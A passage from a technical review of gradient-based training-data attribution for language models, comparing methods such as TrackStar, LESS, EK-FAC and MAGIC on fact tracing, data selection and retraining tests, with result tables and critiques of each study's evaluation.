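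LDS values from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same network, because they depend on how many models each study trains per subset. Suppose the choice of subset and the randomness of training contribute equally to the variance of the outputs. A perfect prediction of the average output would then have a Pearson correlation of only 0.71 with single runs. The correlation would be 0.91 with averages over five runs, as in Park and colleagues' main evaluation, and 0.99 with averages over 50, as in Hong and colleagues'. An LDS of 0.5 in one paper may therefore reflect better predictions than an LDS of 0.6 in another.

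## Comparisons in language models

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on a large text corpus, which takes too much compute to repeat for a test. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An LDS based on 100 random halves of C4 would take 50 times as much compute as the original run. Leave-one-out retraining would also take a lot of compute, and noise between runs would hide the effect of a single passage.

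Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as checking whether the top-scoring passages state the fact that the model produced. For example, a query might be "Carleton College is located in the following country", with the answer "USA". Chang and colleagues used 5,415 such queries and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, 2.5 of these sentences state a given fact. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. If that sentence ranks first for one query and fourth for another, the MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

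Another substitute is to train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how much the probability of the answer rises. Chang and colleagues call this a tail-patch step, and they average the rise over the ten top-scoring passages for each query. This is closer to a causal test than fact retrieval is, but it measures the effect of adding a passage after pretraining, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the corpus. If the model has already learned the passage's content, another step on it may change little, even if the passage was important during pretraining.

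Researchers can also select data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, and measure how well the resulting model performs. Some fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat hundreds of times, which makes retraining tests possible.

### The parts of TrackStar

Chang and colleagues' score, TrackStar, combines most of the corrections from earlier sections:

1. Compute the loss gradient of each passage, summed over its tokens, for all parameters except the token embeddings.
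2. Divide each entry by √V, where V is the running average of squared gradients kept by Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam.
3. Project the result to 65,536 dimensions with a random matrix P.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is the sum of the outer products of the projected gradients, an empirical Fisher up to a constant factor.
5. Scale each vector to unit length.

The score is then the cosine of two whitened gradients:

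score(train, test) = cos(R^(−1/2) P g(test)/√V, R^(−1/2) P g(train)/√V).

Step 2 divides each gradient by √V, which divides their product by V. A step of Adam or Adafactor divides by √V only once, so TrackStar corrects more strongly for steepness than the optimizer does. Chang and colleagues therefore describe step 2 as a diagonal approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

The full method also changes R. All queries of one type share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and passages that resemble the template can rank highly without containing the fact. Chang and colleagues therefore compute a second matrix from the query gradients and mix it with the one from the training passages. For the Wikipedia sentences, they give the query matrix a weight of 0.90. This suppresses roughly the 1,000 strongest directions that the queries share, while the training matrix still determines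 how most other directions are scaled.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 is a search method that matches words with TF-IDF weights, Gecko compares text embeddings, and neither uses the model under study.

| Score | √V | R | Unit length | MRR | Fact in top 10 | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | – | – | – | – | 0.52% |
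| BM25 | – | – | – | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41% |
| Gecko | – | – | – | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31% |
| Grad-Dot | no | no | no | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35% |
| Grad-Cos | no | no | yes | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.65% |
| Matrix only | no | yes | yes | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.85% |
| Optimizer scaling only | yes | no | yes | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.71% |
| Both | yes | yes | yes | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar | yes | mixed | yes | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90% |

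Normalizing gradients to unit length makes the largest difference, as it did in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. It quadruples the MRR and nearly doubles the rise in probability. The matrix R adds 0.20 points to the rise if the gradients are otherwise raw, and 0.16 points if they already have optimizer scaling. Optimizer scaling adds 0.06 points to Grad-Cos but only 0.02 once R is present. The two corrections overlap because both shrink directions in which gradients tend to be large. The mixed matrix mainly improves fact retrieval, as expected if it removes passages that merely resemble the template.

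On the full C4 corpus, Chang and colleagues tested fewer versions, all with optimizer scaling:

| Score | MRR | Fact in top 10 | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54% |
| Dot product, no R | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.04% |
| Cosine, no R | 0.252 | 0.393 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11% |

On C4, the mixed matrix improves the rise in probability by only 8%, compared with 27% on the Wikipedia sentences. Without scaling gradients to unit length, the score is almost useless. C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long, and the dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant ones.

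The curvature matrix R and unit length both help on the tail-patch test, which is surprising. To first order, one training step raises the log-probability of the answer by the dot product of the test gradient and the optimizer's update, so the best forecast should use the optimizer's scaling once, keep the gradient's length and leave out R. Chang and colleagues suggest that the corrections remove noise from the scores. Unit length may also help because Adafactor normally limits the size of an update. A passage with a very long gradient might then move the model no further than an ordinary one, which would make the cosine the better forecast.

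TRAK did very badly in the same experiment, with an MRR of 0.001 and a slight fall in the answer's probability. This is weak evidence about its preconditioner, because other parts of the method also differ. For a passage of many tokens, TRAK computes its factor 1 − p from the average probability, and applying the factor to each token instead raised the MRR to 0.122. TRAK also doesn't normalize its gradient vectors to unit length. The number of candidates matters too, since the same implementation reached an MRR of 0.401 when there were only about 300 distractors per query.

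### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

The method that is best at finding sentences that state a fact can still be poor at finding the ones that affect the model. BM25 finds a sentence stating the fact much more often than TrackStar, but a training step on the sentences it retrieves raises the answer's probability by less than half as much. Even the sentences that the dataset marks as stating the fact have less effect than the sentences TrackStar retrieves.

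Chang and colleagues examined the passages to see why. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages state the fact, and another 40% at least partly match one of the names in it. Some of the partial matches seem to support a guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a first name that alone suggests Ethiopia. When the model was asked for a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

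Other results are harder to justify. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top passage was a podcast page about comics. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages repeated "this entry is only available in English" many times. A training step on such a passage could well make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages, so the passage might do well on the tail-patch test without explaining this particular answer.

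TrackStar's fact retrieval improved with model size and amount of training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on passages that state the fact. But the gap had not closed at 8 billion parameters, and retrieval could also have improved because the gradients of larger models are easier to compare.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution library that offers fact retrieval as a proxy test for models too large to retrain. The proxy ranks BM25 and gradient scores in the wrong order. It does better among the gradient scores, but it still ranks optimizer scaling alone above R alone, while the tail-patch test puts R well ahead.

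### Ten facts and their paraphrases

Klochkov and Liu guessed that steep directions carry sentence structure and common wording. If so, two unrelated sentences should look more alike under raw gradients than under whitened ones. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, write ten sentences about science and history and a paraphrase of each. One sentence says that Neil Armstrong became the first human to set foot on the Moon in 1969, and its paraphrase says that he made history by walking on the lunar surface.

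One study used OPT 1.3B to compute a gradient for each sentence, then compared every pair of sentences by raw cosine and by whitened cosine. The preconditioner was the Gauss-Newton matrix with λ = 5, applied with 1,000 steps of LiSSA. Unrelated sentences generally had a higher raw cosine than whitened cosine. Under the whitened cosine, a sentence was consistently closer to its paraphrase than to unrelated sentences.

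Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, but only ten are paraphrases, and the other 180 reuse the same twenty gradients, so the effective sample is closer to ten than to 190. The sentences come from one source and share a style, which may inflate the raw similarity between unrelated facts. Each paraphrase keeps the distinctive names and numbers of its original ("Apollo 11", "21,000 kilometers"), so simple word matching would probably find the pairs too. Lowering the similarity of unrelated sentences doesn't change a ranking if the paraphrase already came first. The experiment shows how whitening can affect text gradients, but it cannot establish that whitened scores retrieve better training data.

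The calculation is also in doubt because Klochkov and Liu report a solver step size of 0.003, although their own rule gives a limit of about 0.0013 for this model. With a largest eigenvalue of 780, each step would multiply the error in the steepest direction by 1 − 0.003 × 785 ≈ −1.36, so the solver would diverge. Either one of the reported numbers is wrong or the largest eigenvalue was lower on the data they used here.

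Examples from another attribution library support the same conclusion as the paraphrases. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the scores of a training paragraph among its tokens, using Pythia-410M. The query was the name of the city where Michael Jordan went to high school, and the paragraph states that it was Wilmington. Grad-Dot gave the largest share of the score to the word "in" and the second largest to "Wil", the first part of the city's name. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave the largest share to "Wil" and almost none to the text after the school's name. This resembles the way TF-IDF discounts common words. Liu and colleagues offer the examples as illustrations and estimated the curvature from only 32 paragraphs.

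### Selecting data for fine-tuning

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use gradients to choose examples for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow written instructions. They start from about 270,000 training examples and a handful of examples of the skill they want. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. Only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, are trainable.
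2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for each candidate example, and project it to 8,192 dimensions.
3. Average the raw gradients of the target examples for each subtask, and take the cosine between this average and each candidate's update. Add up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.
4. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5%.

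LESS extends TracIn to Adam without using a Hessian or Fisher matrix. This choice suits its purpose, which is to identify examples that would help in further training.

Xia and colleagues use the cosine because the dot product favours short examples. They average the gradient over the tokens of a completion, and token gradients partly cancel, so longer completions have gradients with smaller norms. Models trained on examples chosen by dot product did markedly worse than those trained on examples chosen by cosine. Chang and colleagues sum over tokens instead, and their dot product favoured long passages. If token gradients were independent and had equal norms, a sequence with four times as many tokens would have an average gradient with half the norm and a summed gradient with twice the norm. The cosine is the same whether the token gradients are averaged or summed.

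LESS applies the optimizer's scaling only to the training gradient, while TrackStar applies it to both the training and test gradients. This can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, take V = (100, 1) and ignore momentum. Scaling only the training gradients gives A, B and C cosines of 0.995, 0.100 and 0.353 with the test gradient, so A ranks first. Scaling both gives cosines of 0.707, 0.707 and 0.865, so C ranks first. Momentum adds a further difference because, with Adam's usual settings, a candidate's gradient has a weight of only one tenth in the update's numerator. The other nine tenths go to a running average that is the same for every candidate.

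In tests of general knowledge, multilingual question answering and reasoning, models trained on the 5% of the data that LESS selected often did better than models trained on all of it. Examples chosen with a small model also helped larger ones. These results support the procedure as a whole, but they don't show how much Adam's scaling contributes compared with cosine similarity or the warm-up training. The closest later test is in the TrackStar table, where adding optimizer scaling to Grad-Cos slightly improved both measures. That test is only indirect evidence about LESS, because it traced facts, used Adafactor without momentum and scaled both gradients.

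The identity can also be useful for selecting training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions to improve its summaries of chat conversations. At every step they computed Grad-Dot scores between the examples in the batch and a target example, and dropped the lower-scoring half. When they ranked the examples separately for each layer, the perplexity on the target task (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5.11, compared with 6.31 for training on everything. A one-step score suits this use, but they did not compare it with dropping a random half of each batch. Training on all the data made the target perplexity drift upwards, so part of the gain might come from using less data.

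Selecting data is also a different task from attribution. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution methods should prove useful for pretraining decisions, but warns that the examples with the most influence in the past need not be the best ones to train on next.

### A negative result for fine-tuned chat models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on small datasets where they thought they knew which examples were influential. In one task, a few harmful examples undo a model's safety training, and influence functions should trace a harmful answer to those examples. In other tasks, they should trace a sentence to training examples with the same emotion or the same grammatical transformation.

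One study compared Grad-Dot, LiSSA and DataInf with the similarity of the model's hidden representations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked example was of the right kind. Harmful examples made up a quarter of the data in the first task. The emotion task had five classes, and the transformation task had ten.

| Score | Harmful, Llama | Harmful, Mistral | Emotion, Llama | Emotion, Mistral | Grammar, Llama | Grammar, Mistral |
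|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 29.2 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 14.0 | 54.0 |
| LiSSA | 40.8 | 35.0 | 27.2 | 43.7 | 15.0 | 54.1 |
| DataInf | 52.5 | 7.5 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
| Hidden representations | 97.5 | 98.3 | 88.5 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 |

The preconditioner has no consistent effect. DataInf beats Grad-Dot in every Llama column but does worse in every Mistral column. LiSSA is within one point of Grad-Dot in all but one column, which suggests that the solver barely changed the gradient. For a query about insider trading, both methods returned the same irrelevant example, an explanation of linear regression. Heavy damping or too few steps would produce this result, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an accurate inverse would perform.

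All three gradient scores also keep the gradient's length. Testing Grad-Cos would have shown whether length was the main problem here. Li and colleagues instead blame errors in the inverse, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence. They consider the definition the most fundamental problem, because a change in the parameters does not necessarily change the model's behaviour.

Their tasks assume that the most influential examples belong to the same class as the query. This is plausible for the harmful data, since fine-tuning on benign examples alone left the safety training almost intact. For the emotion and transformation datasets, the task is in effect Hanawa and colleagues' class test, which does not measure how well a method predicts the effects of retraining. On a third dataset of this kind, with ten types of arithmetic problem, every method was right at least 94% of the time,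 so the failure does not occur on every dataset.

### Repeating short fine-tuning runs

Two of the 2026 library papers test their scores against retraining. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets and computed the LDS for 50 queries. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 short sequences for 16 steps. They then replayed each run, leaving out one of 50 sequences each time, and correlated the scores with the changes in loss.

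Both papers include MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through every training step. AdamW-influence, in Liu and colleagues' library, follows each example's Adam update through the remaining steps. "Masked" means the method used only random subsets of the parameters. A dash means the method was not in the comparison or exceeded the available memory or disk space.

| Method | GPT-2, LDS | GPT-2, one removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B, one removed | OLMo-3-7B, one removed |
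|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.833 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, full | – | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, masked | – | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, projected | – | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.983, so neither noise between runs nor the assumption of additivity can explain the low scores of the other methods in that experiment. EK-FAC and TrackStar lack information about the course of training, which no preconditioner at the final checkpoint can fully replace. Quirke and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the method closest to full unrolling that their resources allow. For models published without intermediate checkpoints, such as Llama and Qwen, users can apply such methods only to their own fine-tuning runs.

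EK-FAC with full gradients beats TrackStar in every column, although TrackStar does better on the tail-patch test than any simpler score in Chang and colleagues' comparison. Besides using a different matrix, TrackStar compresses the gradients and discards their length, which is a disadvantage when the task is to rank 50 sequences by how much their removal matters.

Neither comparison includes Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos. These baselines would have been especially useful for the 16-step runs, because the unrolled formula gives curvature little weight when training is short. In those runs, a dot product with Adam's scaling might have done as well as EK-FAC, whose damping was a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue regardless of training length.
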